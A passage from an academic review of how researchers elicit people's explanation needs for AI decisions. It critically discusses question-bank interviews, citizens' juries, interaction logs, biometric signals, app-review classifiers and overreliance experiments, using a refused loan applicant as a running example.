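The contents of the list probably matter more than the blank card for finding needs that people haven't noticed. A bank could ask its loan officers and complaints staff what tends to go wrong, and add questions that no explanation technique answers. One line could read "Which facts about me did you use, and where did you get them?", and our applicant would only have to recognise the question rather than think of it.

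## Informing people before and while they are asked

A list can remind people of a question, but people often think of a question only after hearing the answer to another. Suppose our applicant asks a bank clerk why the bank refused her, and he says an existing debt counted against her. She has paid off everything she owed, so she asks which debt he means. That second question would uncover the mistake in her credit file, and she could hardly have asked it without the first answer. Some researchers therefore let people learn about a system while they work out what they need to know.

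### Half an hour of questions and answers

Schmude and colleagues tried this with 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Twelve discussed an algorithm that a private company had developed for Austria's public employment agency, which never put it into use. The algorithm predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality, to help counsellors decide what support to offer. The other twelve discussed a wristband for geriatric care that raises an alarm when the wearer falls and also records sleep, movement and eating. Most participants were people such a system might affect, including job-seekers and retired people. The rest were likely users: six personnel counsellors, two care workers and a doctor.

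Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. After reading a short description, they had 15 minutes to ask an interviewer anything they liked. They then received a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank and had another 15 minutes. The interviewer answered aloud from prepared material without giving an opinion. If the material contained no answer, the interviewer asked why the participant wanted to know, much as Taylor's librarians did.

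| Subject | Questions | What people asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 69 | Why an agency wants the system, how it would introduce it, who is responsible |
| Use | 89 | How to operate it, who can see the data, how to correct a mistake |
| Data | 43 | What the system learned from, where the data came from, whether they are safe |
| Specifications | 187 | Which factors it considers, what it can do, what mistakes it makes |

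The figure for context seems too low. The paper's counts for the separate topics add up to 78, and the difference matches nine questions about whether it was right to use the system at all.

Most of the questions about data, and many of those about specifications, came up only after participants had the Question Bank, and they took some of them from it word for word. Nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had seen the list. These figures are therefore weak evidence that AI novices mostly want technical details. They suggest that a list steers people, although the second 15 minutes might have brought out different questions anyway, once participants had asked the ones they thought of themselves. Some technical questions came up without prompting, including most of those about which factors the employment algorithm considered and a few about errors and limitations.

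The list also created new explanation needs. Participants asked 14 questions about what machine-learning terms meant, and one job-seeker did not understand how "training" data differed from ordinary input.

People's questions depended heavily on the system. The employment algorithm accounted for 28 of the 31 questions about factors and 13 of the 14 about how a system would affect relations between people. The wristband accounted for 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation. People who saw high risks tended to ask why anyone wanted the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

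One exchange shows how an answer can create a need. A personnel counsellor asked what "regional labour market", one of the algorithm's factors, meant. The interviewer explained that it was supposed to show how many jobs were available, but that it also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor found this discriminatory and later voted against the system. Few people would ask in advance whether a factor with such a harmless name might be a proxy for something else.

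### Understanding and confidence

Participants rated their understanding of the system and their confidence in their decision on five-point scales, once before asking questions and once after voting. Understanding rose for only four people, fell for six and stayed the same for 13. One participant declined to vote and did not give a second rating. Confidence rose for nine people, and they could say little about why it had risen when their understanding had not.

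The ratings for understanding had little room to rise. Only four of the 24 participants said at the start that they did not understand the system well, although they had read just a short description. This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth, in which case a lower rating might be a sign of progress. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Schmude and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people felt they understood less even though tests showed they understood more. But they did not test their own participants, so we can't tell who learned the most.

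People who felt they understood the system well could also differ greatly in what they were able to say about it. One counsellor said that the algorithm should help decide which support measure to offer a job-seeker, and that it was unclear how the developers had created it. A retired participant in the wristband group mentioned watching television programmes about AI. A designer who saw only the two ratings would have no reason to treat these people differently, even though the counsellor had already identified something to ask about.

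The rise in confidence is difficult to interpret. People may reasonably feel surer of a decision after asking everything they wanted to ask. But they gave the second rating after voting, and committing to a choice could make them more confident regardless of what they had learned. The study also had no comparison group that voted without asking questions.

Even after half an hour of conversation and a list, several participants said in the closing interviews that they felt they were missing something important but could not say what. Others wanted someone else to judge for them, and one asked how the interviewer would have voted. A few said they would probably not care about the system even if an agency used it on them. One job-seeker explained that the system served the agency's interests rather than their own. A survey would probably record this person as needing no explanation, when the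 problem was that they did not expect an explanation to change anything.

### Five days of teaching

A citizens' jury gives people far more time to learn. Its members are a small cross-section of the public who hear evidence on a policy question for several days, discuss it and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury's 18 members spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers chose members to match the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match the results of a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions.

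The first two days were mostly teaching. Jurors watched a general film about AI. A statistician spoke about how to balance accuracy against explanation, and a lawyer spoke about data protection. A computer scientist then argued for putting accuracy first, and a professor of robot ethics argued for explanation. On the next two days, jurors considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching patients with donor kidneys, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

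In each scenario, the jurors chose between the same three systems, which van der Veer and colleagues describe as follows. System A followed rules written by human experts, was right 75% of the time and could fully explain its decisions. System B used a random forest, an older machine-learning method, and was right 85% of the time, the same as a human expert. It could show which factors mattered but not how. System C used a deep neural network and was right 95% of the time, but gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted and how many thought it very or fairly important for the person concerned to get an explanation.

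| Scenario | Explanation important | System A (75%, full) | System B (85%, partial) | System C (95%, none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 10 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 24 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors wanted the right diagnosis quickly and thought explanations could wait. They also pointed out that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. In the other two scenarios, they wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, improve their chances next time, and check for bias. Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because jurors doubted there was always a single best person for the job. Their views on recruitment may also reflect how they joined the jury, since 32 of the 36 had answered an advertisement on a job website. Many had probably applied for jobs recently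 and knew what it was like to be rejected without a reason.

Nobody on either jury thought AI decisions should always come with an explanation. Only one juror wanted explanations where a human would not normally give one. The scenarios did not include lending, but our applicant's case resembles recruitment more than stroke diagnosis. She can act on the reasons, and banks in some countries already have to give them.

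### What the choice left out

The jurors voted on a trade-off between accuracy and explanations that people may not face in reality. The organisers picked the accuracy figures to make the options clearly different, and van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model can sometimes be about as accurate as a complex one. They compare the result with a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI without being asked to give up any accuracy for it.

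The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, helped commission the juries to help it prepare its guidance on explaining AI decisions. Its *Project explAIn* interim report (2019) acknowledges that the design may have led jurors to put too much weight on accuracy. The questions may have encouraged them to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. Some industry representatives who later discussed the results wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined getting a wrong diagnosis.

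One juror's remark about the kidney scenario supports this suspicion. The juror compared a matched patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came out. That comparison reflects only the winner's point of view. The system gave priority only to patients with a low risk of rejecting the kidney. A patient it passed over would be in much the same position as our applicant, and would probably have more questions than a matched patient.

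Jurors also heard from different kinds of witnesses. For the medical scenarios, these were a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The choice of witnesses could therefore explain some of the contrast between medical and non-medical cases, although it is hard to say which way it influenced jurors.

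People also preferred accuracy when they were given only short definitions instead of five days of teaching. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. Respondents rated the importance of an AI system being explainable at about 3.7 out of 5 on average. The average stayed above "moderately important" even for a system that was right 90% of the time. But when they had to trade explainability against accuracy on a slider, they leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when the stakes were high, though only by a tiny amount in the largest study. High stakes were also when they had rated explanations as most important.

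The slider was a harsh test, because at one end the system was completely explainable but "not at all accurate", and hardly anyone would want to be subject to such a system. Still, the surveys and the juries together suggest that the forced choice affects people's answers at least as much as the teaching does. The same person may say that explanations are very important in answer to one question and give them up for accuracy in answer to another.

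A more basic limitation for designers is that the ICO never asked jurors what an explanation should contain, what form it should take or when it should arrive. The reasons jurors gave do show what they wanted explanations for. A bank could start from those purposes, but it would still have to find out that someone challenging a refusal needs to know which debts are on record.

### Conversation as a way of finding needs

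In the interviews and the juries, people helped decide what they learned by asking questions. The person explaining also learns from those questions. In *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues studied nine conversations in which one student explained the board game Quarto to another. They interviewed the explainers before and after each conversation and showed them recordings of it to find out what they had noticed.

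Explainers usually began with the pieces and the rules, and often didn't anticipate that listeners would also want to know the purpose of a move until the listeners asked. In Quarto, players choose the piece that their opponent must place, and one listener wanted to know why anyone would hand over a piece that lets the other player win. A complete list of rules would not have answered this. The researchers interviewed only the explainers, so they know what the explainers thought the listeners needed but not whether the listeners received it.

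A system that takes free-form questions could collect information about its users in the same way, and language models make such systems much easier to build. A model can answer a question, prompt the person for their reason for asking, and record both the question and the reason. Designers also learn from each question what someone facing a real decision wants explained.

But the first answer strongly influences what comes next. Suppose our applicant asks the bank's assistant why the bank refused her, and it replies that her income counted most against her. She will probably ask how much more she would have to earn, and they could talk for a long time without mentioning her debts. If the assistant instead replies that the bank counted her income and one existing debt, and gives the debt's amount and source, she is likely to see the mistake at once. Both answers are true, and after either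 one she may feel that the assistant has dealt with her question.

Schaffer and colleagues suggest that an explanation could end when listeners know enough and express no further interest. Lack of interest is easy to observe but unreliable on its own, since Miyake and Norman's beginners also asked fewer questions when they were lost. An assistant would have to check what the person has understood, for example by asking her to say in her own words why the bank refused her. If our applicant's answer included "because I don't earn enough", the assistant could ask whether the debt also looked right to her.

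Schmude and colleagues considered building a generative explainer from their material but saw several difficulties. Its sources may contradict each other, and questions about why an institution wants a system have no neutral answer. The model may also make things up, which AI novices would find very hard to notice. Models have improved since 2024, but a bank's assistant that cannot see an applicant's file could still give her a plausible general reason for the refusal. The Copilot users who took citations as proof of accuracy would probably have accepted it. Several participants in Schmude and colleagues' study also said they liked talking to a person, and they might have asked a machine fewer questions.

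Neither study can show whether conversation leads lay people to ask better questions or only makes them more confident. Both involved people explaining things to people, and neither compared the quality of early and late questions. The counsellor's discovery about the regional labour market is a good example of conversation leading to better questions, but the nine people who became more confident, mostly without feeling that they understood more, could be examples of either. A useful test would include a known mistake in the system's information and count how many people ask a question that would expose it, because confidence ratings alone would favour an assistant that sounds convincing.

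### Better founded, or an echo of the teacher?

Teaching people about uses of AI can change their views of them. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a deliberative poll, in which people answer a survey, learn about and discuss a subject, then answer the survey again. The poll covered the use of AI in relocating refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in parole decisions. Participants were more supportive of these uses overall afterwards. The study had a control group, so the change probably came from taking part rather than from events in the news.

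The citizens' jurors seem to have moved in a similar direction. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a page by the juries' organisers, they began by worrying about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over. They then realised that banks and dating apps already used AI, and came to see benefits such as fewer human errors. Their views may have changed because knowledge replaced vague fears, or because they spent a week with people who work on AI. It therefore matters who does the teaching. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, analyses a more recent poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Stanford researchers ran with Meta, a company that sells AI products. Meta's involvement need not have biased the material, but readers need to see it to judge.

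In the employment group, the interviewer answered everyone from the same material, yet people's views of the risks and benefits moved in very different directions, and they voted six to five against the algorithm. This suggests that they were not just echoing the interviewer. Each participant had asked about different things and weighed the answers according to their own experience. The wristband group voted eleven to one in favour, but most of them had liked the wristband from the start.

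The jury results are less reassuring on this point. Van der Veer and colleagues ran both juries the same way to make the results comparable, which meant that both heard the same witnesses. When the juries agree, as they did about strokes and kidneys, the agreement could come from the jurors' values or from the witnesses' arguments. Using different witnesses for the second jury would have been a better check. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. Both juries had the same teaching, so the difference must come from the jurors, their discussions or chance. People who talk to each other for five days also influence each other, so the 36 votes are weaker evidence than 36 separate opinions.

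Even if the teaching is perfectly balanced, informed participants no longer represent uninformed users. Most people who receive a refusal letter will not have spent half an hour asking questions about the system, let alone five days, so an explanation that satisfies a juror may mean nothing to them. As with lists, researchers therefore have to ask the open question first, preferably before any discussion, because even thinking aloud can change which explanation people prefer. The jurors voted on the scenarios only after two days of teaching, so nobody knows how they would have voted beforehand.

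The earlier and later answers are useful for different decisions. Suppose our applicant first asks the bank for the factor weights and then, after learning what a credit file is, asks to see the debts on record. The later answer is the better guide to what the refusal notice should contain. From the earlier one, the bank can learn that many readers will not know why the notice lists their debts, so it should add a line asking them to check that each debt is theirs and still unpaid.

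## Inferring needs from what people do

Even a well-informed applicant can tell the bank only about the gaps in her understanding that she has noticed. Researchers have therefore tried to infer explanation needs without asking, using what people click, how their bodies react, and what they write about software unprompted. It is hard to infer a gap in someone's understanding from something observable, such as a click.

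### Counting which explanations people open

The most direct method is to put explanations into a program and record which ones people open. In *Explanations on Demand*, Deters, Droste and colleagues (2023) gave participants an explainer they could use at any point in a program and logged their requests. They inferred that people who opened an explanation wanted it at that moment.

Having people open an explanation themselves counters the why-not mentality because they have to interrupt their task to click and read. People who only think an explanation would be nice to have will mostly carry on working. The effort has to stay small, though, or people with real but modest needs will not ask either. Study participants may also mind an interruption less than they would at work, so their requests could still overstate the need.

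The drawback is that explanations must be written before anyone can open them. Deters and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that writing explanations for every part of a system in advance takes too much time to be practical, especially for large systems. Suppose a program has 300 buttons, fields and results, and each needs three explanations. To learn which few were worth writing, the team would have to write 900 texts and revise them with every update. A language model could draft them, but someone would still have to check them.

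A version that takes less work to build is a button with no explanation behind it. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Toward Personalized XAI* with a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every choice has to fit with the others. The program monitors how students use it. When it predicts that a student is learning little, it gives a hint, such as to press the reset button less often. In a pilot study with nine students, an "explain hint" button opened a short form where they could say what explanation they would have liked.

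The students pressed the button for 51% of the hints. In 21 of their 44 responses, they asked why the program had given the hint. In 14 they asked how it had chosen the hint, and in 6 they said they wanted no explanation. But "why" and "how" were the only explanations listed on the form, and the researchers had told the students that they wanted ideas for explanations. In a finished product, people would also soon stop pressing a button that never explained anything.

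Conati and colleagues then wrote six pages of explanations and offered them to 30 students who each received at least one hint. Twenty-four students opened the explanations, on average for three-quarters of their hints. Which pages they opened depended partly on the layout. The two pages nearest the start received about two-thirds of the visits, and nobody opened the furthest page, which explained how the program ranked its hints. Students may never have got that far, so a designer could be wrong to conclude from the log that nobody needed that page.

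People may also open an explanation without reading it. An eye tracker showed that students spent between under a second and 140 seconds looking at explanations for each hint. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking looked for longer, so a log of requests may partly measure personality. The log also doesn't show whether explanations help. Students who opened explanations achieved 49% of the possible improvement between two tests, compared with 45% for students who had no explanations available, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

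### Signs of being stuck

Confused people often show signs of it even if they don't open anything. To find out which signs to look for, Deters and colleagues asked the 66 people in their 2025 survey what they had done and felt each time they needed an explanation. The resulting catalogue lists 17 behaviours, 8 system events, and 14 emotional or physical reactions.

The most common behaviour by far, which came up 44 times, was moving back and forth through a program, for example searching through its settings. Others included abandoning a task, repeating an action, clicking rapidly on something that doesn't respond, and doing nothing for a while. The system events included crashes, long loading times, the first use of a complex function, and unusual results, such as a navigation app suggesting an unfamiliar route. A program could detect these signs and either report them to its designers or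 offer an explanation on the spot. The timing would depend on the sign. One wrong password is probably a typo, but several in a row may mean the person needs help.

Deters and colleagues compiled the catalogue by asking people what they remembered, even though it is supposed to help designers avoid asking people. They acknowledge that it therefore leaves out anything people did without noticing. They had not yet tested whether the signs work in practice.

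The survey also started from needs rather than behaviour. Participants described what they did when they were confused, but not how often they did the same things when they weren't. People also go back and forth when comparing two products, and abandon purchases when they change their minds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 of every 100 users are confused, and that 40% of the confused users and 20% of the others go back and forth. The program would flag 4 confused users and 18 others, so about four in five flags would be wrong even though the behaviour is twice as common among confused users.

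Some needs rarely show in what people do. Participants reported a recognisable behaviour for more than 80% of their needs about how to operate software and about 90% of their needs about how the software behaved. The figure was under 30% for unfamiliar terms and other domain knowledge, and one in eleven for privacy and security. This makes sense because someone who wonders what a word means or where their data goes can usually still finish the task. Our applicant's need is similar, since an outdated entry in her credit file does not stop her from using the bank's website.

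Designers can also learn little from a sign about what the person wants to know. Participants mentioned going back and forth for every category of need, from operating the software to privacy. Deters and colleagues suggest following up such observations with interviews. The designer would again be asking people, but about a moment that had just happened rather than an imagined one.

### Skin and pulse

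Confusion can be stressful, and stress affects the body. In Deters and colleagues' Excel experiment, the nine participants wore a watch that measured skin conductance, blood volume pulse, heart rate and skin temperature. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, about two seconds after the trigger. Blood volume pulse measures changes in the amount of blood near the skin. The researchers compared the timing of unusual values with the moments when the screen recordings showed that someone was stuck.

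Temperature rose steadily throughout and heart rate varied irregularly, so neither was useful. The other two measures did somewhat better. The table combines the results for the two tasks in which the recordings showed a need.

| Measure | Needs detected | Unusual values that coincided with a need |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 5 of 12 | 13 of 19 |
| Blood volume pulse | 7 of 12 | 30 of 112 |

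The researchers preferred skin conductance because it gave fewer false alarms, but four of the nine participants showed no peaks in skin conductance. The best detection rates in the paper, 57% for skin conductance and 85% for blood volume pulse, come from only one task, in which the graph looked different from the instructions. When participants had to rotate text, each measure detected one of five needs. Perhaps an unexpected result shocks people more than not being able to find a button, but nine people are too few to tell.

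Deters and colleagues suggest looking for points in a program where several users' skin conductance peaks, since this is unlikely to be a coincidence. These peaks might reveal shared confusion, if enough users agreed to wear a watch that measures skin conductance. But confusion would still be hard to distinguish from other kinds of stress. For example, a loan refusal would probably upset our applicant even if she understood it perfectly.

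The experiment also tested the watch only on needs that were already visible in the screen recordings, so it can't show whether the body reacts to needs that leave no other trace. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* concludes that biometric data is not yet a reliable predictor of explanation needs.

### Questions and complaints in app reviews

App reviews record what people say, but people write them without being prompted by a question or a list, and care enough to spend time on them. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* examined 5,564 reviews and found an explanation need in 285 (5.1%), counting only those in which people asked a question or otherwise expressed a need for an explanation. The share ranged from none of the 100 reviews of a fitness app to 15 of the 100 reviews of the McDonald's app. One reviewer complained that their credit had gone up ten points in three months and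 then dropped seven, which made no sense to them.

In almost half of the 285 reviews, the person's main problem was one that an explanation alone would not have solved, such as an error or a missing feature.

Because a developer would have to read about 20 reviews to find one need, researchers have tried to automate the search. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* compared BERT, a language model that the researchers trained on labelled examples, with a simple rule that flagged any review containing a question mark or the word "why". Both scored 93% on a set of reviews, half of which contained a need. The paper then tested both on 486 reviews of four other apps, where needs were as rare as usual.

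Obaidi, Deters and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews*, searched 2,366 reviews of navigation apps from the German company Graphmasters for a long list of words and phrases. The table shows the results as counts calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Reviews | Needs present | Needs found | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark or "why" | 486 | 24 | 16 | 41 |
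| BERT | 486 | 24 | 19 | 51 |
| Word and phrase list | 2,366 | 158 | 131 | 548 |

With BERT, a developer could find 19 of the 24 needs by reading 51 flagged reviews instead of all 486, although nearly two-thirds of the flagged reviews would be false alarms. The paper summarises BERT's performance on the new apps as 86%, which is flattering because the score treats finding needs as almost 20 times as important as avoiding false alarms and averages in the reviews without needs, which are much easier to classify. Obaidi and colleagues' most prominent figure, 79.2%, is how often their system sent a need to a suitable team within the company, counting second and third choices as correct. It doesn't measure how well the system finds needs.

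Implicit needs, in which people express confusion without asking anything, are harder to find. Only 13% of the reviews that the word list labelled as containing an implicit need actually contained one. Yet these needs are common. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) uses 2,185 reviews that contained needs, and 728 of them expressed those needs only implicitly. The researchers selected the reviews partly to include such cases, so the true proportion may be different.

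Today's language models interpret text much better than BERT and would probably detect more implied confusion. But people don't always agree on what counts as a need. When two people labelled the same 485 reviews for *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, at least one found a need in 37, but both found one in only 13. A classifier trained on such labels learns one group's judgement.

Even a perfect classifier could work only with what the reviewer wrote. Graphmasters resolved 139 of its 158 needs, but some of the others were too vague, such as "Sometimes weird lines appear on the map". One of Taylor's librarians would have asked what the person was doing when the lines appeared. People who are less comfortable with technology may also write fewer reviews, as *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* warns. Decision subjects may not write any, since a refused applicant might have dealt with the bank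 only by post.

### When people do nothing

Most people never write a review, and many never open an explanation, but they may still need explanations. The tutoring study is one of the few that can check this, because Conati and colleagues asked the six students who never opened an explanation why they hadn't.

Three said the hint was clear enough without an explanation. The other three had not wanted the hint. One preferred to skip it and get on with the task, and another found it useless and expected the explanation to be no better. Someone who doesn't seek an explanation may therefore have understood already, or may not care.

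It can also mean that someone has misunderstood without realising it. None of the six gave this reason, but nobody could, because a student who misreads a hint without noticing will say it was clear. A few of them may have had a gap in their understanding, since the program gave hints only to students it predicted were learning little, and an earlier evaluation had found such predictions correct 84% of the time. A student who dismissed the hint as useless may have been right, or may have been the one who most needed to know why it had appeared. Test scores might have helped to settle this, but Conati and colleagues left these six out of their comparison because the students never saw the explanations and so could not have learned from them.

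More detailed records of behaviour don't necessarily help. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studied people using a tool for judging whether an algorithm is fair, which showed further explanations when they clicked or moved the mouse over parts of the screen. How often they did this was unrelated to how well they understood the tool. Curious people explored the details and confused people searched them for help, so the two looked the same in the records. Some participants went through the tutorial quickly and hardly used these explanations, but not because they already understood the tool, and several of them were overconfident.

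One solution is to combine records of use with a measure of performance. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) does this for students with access to an AI system in class, and labels "self-sufficient" students separately from "disengaged strugglers". It treats these labels as interpretations of one student's behaviour on one assignment rather than diagnoses. Teachers can tell the two groups apart because assignments have marks. A bank has no marks for its applicants, but after sending a refusal notice it could ask them a short question, such as which debts the bank had counted, and compare their answers with its records.

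Behaviour is therefore better evidence of confusion than of errors people haven't noticed. If the refusal puzzled our applicant, she might search the bank's website, open an explanation or complain, but if she assumed her income was too low, she would close the notice and leave no trace. To find the error, the bank would have to look for signs of it in its own data rather than her behaviour. For example, it could ask applicants to list their debts, compare the list with the credit agency's file, and show them both if they differed. A difference would not prove that the file was wrong, because people forget debts and sometimes hide them. But the applicant would see the old debt next to her own answer, even if the refusal hadn't puzzled her.

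## Whether the explanations people prefer help them decide well

A bank could show applicants several versions of its refusal notice and keep the one they like best. Liking an explanation after seeing it differs from naming a need beforehand, so experiments on what people prefer are only indirect evidence about stated needs. People who have just used an explanation know much more about it than people who can only imagine it, so if they can't tell whether it helped them, people asked in advance will probably do no better. They might do better, though, because someone who states a need beforehand knows what they are trying to do and hasn't yet been swayed by a well-written explanation.

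Many of these experiments measure overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Explanations are supposed to reduce overreliance by letting people see where the system made a mistake. Researchers look separately at the cases where the system was wrong, because people who always follow a fairly accurate system can still score well overall.

### Preferring one explanation, catching mistakes with another

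*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people to judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer to each of the 24 questions and was wrong on six. For half of the questions, the explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the other half it showed four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar. In one case, people could discover by comparing the photographs that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

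The analysis covered 102 people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the advice alone, and 18 had no AI. When the 65 had to choose, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients (p = 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in twenty). Slightly larger shares trusted it (65%) and found it more helpful (68%).

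When the AI was wrong, however, these people answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the examples (p = 0.01). Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever they got one of these cases wrong, they had followed the AI's bad advice. This happened 52% of the time with the lists and 37% with the examples.

People did not necessarily choose the worse AI overall. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 81% of the time with the lists and 78% with the examples, and total accuracy did not differ significantly. Based on these averages, people would do better overall with the lists if the AI were right more than about five times in six, though the gap between 81% and 78% may be due to chance. Whether the preference was a mistake depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. For example, a bank that refuses people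 because of false records should care more about the errors than about average accuracy.

The figures are also group averages, so they don't show that the people who liked the lists were the ones who missed mistakes with them. Each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They also simulated the AI, so the findings depend less on 2020 technology than those of most studies from that time.

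### Predicting the AI's answer instead of deciding

Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, which stands in for the decision users face. The most common one is predicting the AI's answer. Chromik and colleagues' lending study used eight such prediction questions, whereas real lenders want to know who will repay.

Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 other people a proxy task with the same meals, in which they saw the true fat content and an explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. Another 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions while thinking aloud. The table compares them with the 65 people who made the decisions in silence.

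| Task | People | Preferred the examples | Correct with lists when the AI was wrong | Correct with examples when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with the AI's advice | 65 | 37% | 48% | 63% |
| Predicting the AI's answer | 183 | 62% | 41% | 40% |
| Deciding while thinking aloud | 11 | 8 of 11 | not reported | not reported |

A designer who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that both explanations worked equally well and that people liked the examples better. The designer would then have chosen the examples, which by luck are also the explanation that helps people catch errors.

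The proxy task asked people which AI they would prefer if they had to judge the fat content of meals themselves. This hypothetical question is close to what designers ask when they elicit needs. Most people chose the examples, while most of those who actually had to judge the meals preferred the lists. So a hypothetical answer can differ from a real preference and still be the better guide to what helps.

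Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People asked to predict the AI's answer have to study the explanation, and in that task they found the lists more demanding and liked them less. Someone making a real decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice. This account is plausible, but the experiment with real decisions can't confirm it because it did not ask how demanding each explanation was.

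Thinking aloud may have a similar effect, because people who have to talk about an explanation pay more attention to it. Eight out of 11 could easily be due to chance, and graduate students may have different tastes from online workers. But researchers eliciting explanation needs often ask people to think aloud, as Sipos and colleagues did with their art historians, so they may be collecting the preferences of unusually attentive users. Several of the 11 also said that the examples made mistakes easier to spot, yet accepted wrong advice more often with them, the reverse of the result from the larger group.

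### Making people think before they accept advice

If people often skip explanations, a better explanation may help less than a design that makes them stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who again looked at photographs of meals. This time they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

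Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs required people to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for measures such as checklists that interrupt quick judgements. In a sixth condition, people had no AI.

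| Measure | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted its suggestions (1 to 5) | (no advice) | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

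The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003), but when the AI was wrong, people still found the right ingredient much less often than those who had no AI. Total accuracy did not improve either. People caught more of the AI's errors, but the averages imply that when it was right, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% with the simple ones. Making people more sceptical probably led them to reject some good advice too.

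Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. Although people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, the differences in trust and preference were not significant. The claim rests largely on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. Some of that would happen with any design, because people who trust a system follow its advice even when it is wrong.

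The pattern is clearer among the half of participants who most enjoy effortful thinking. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75). Yet when the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of their decisions that were fully correct from 2% to 11%. The other half rated both kinds of design about equally, and their improvement from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

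Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing. Their 214 online participants reviewed a language model's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

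The people who looked for assumptions missed the fewest mistakes and those who answered the what-if question missed the most, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear whether looking for assumptions helps.

The paper's abstract also says that people found the what-if question more helpful, although it worked less well. But in the results, the helpfulness ratings for the two exercises do not differ significantly. People rated doing both exercises highest, yet doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. This is a better example of people liking something that doesn't help them. In interviews, though, 12 people tried the two exercises separately, and half preferred looking for assumptions, the exercise that had worked best online.

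The analysis is also inconsistent. In a statistical model in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33% compared with 52% for the control group. The model also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted mistakes, whereas the raw figures show them doing worse. Coding the outcome backwards would explain both reversals. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve this, the study adds little to the case for either exercise.

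### When the most popular explanation works best

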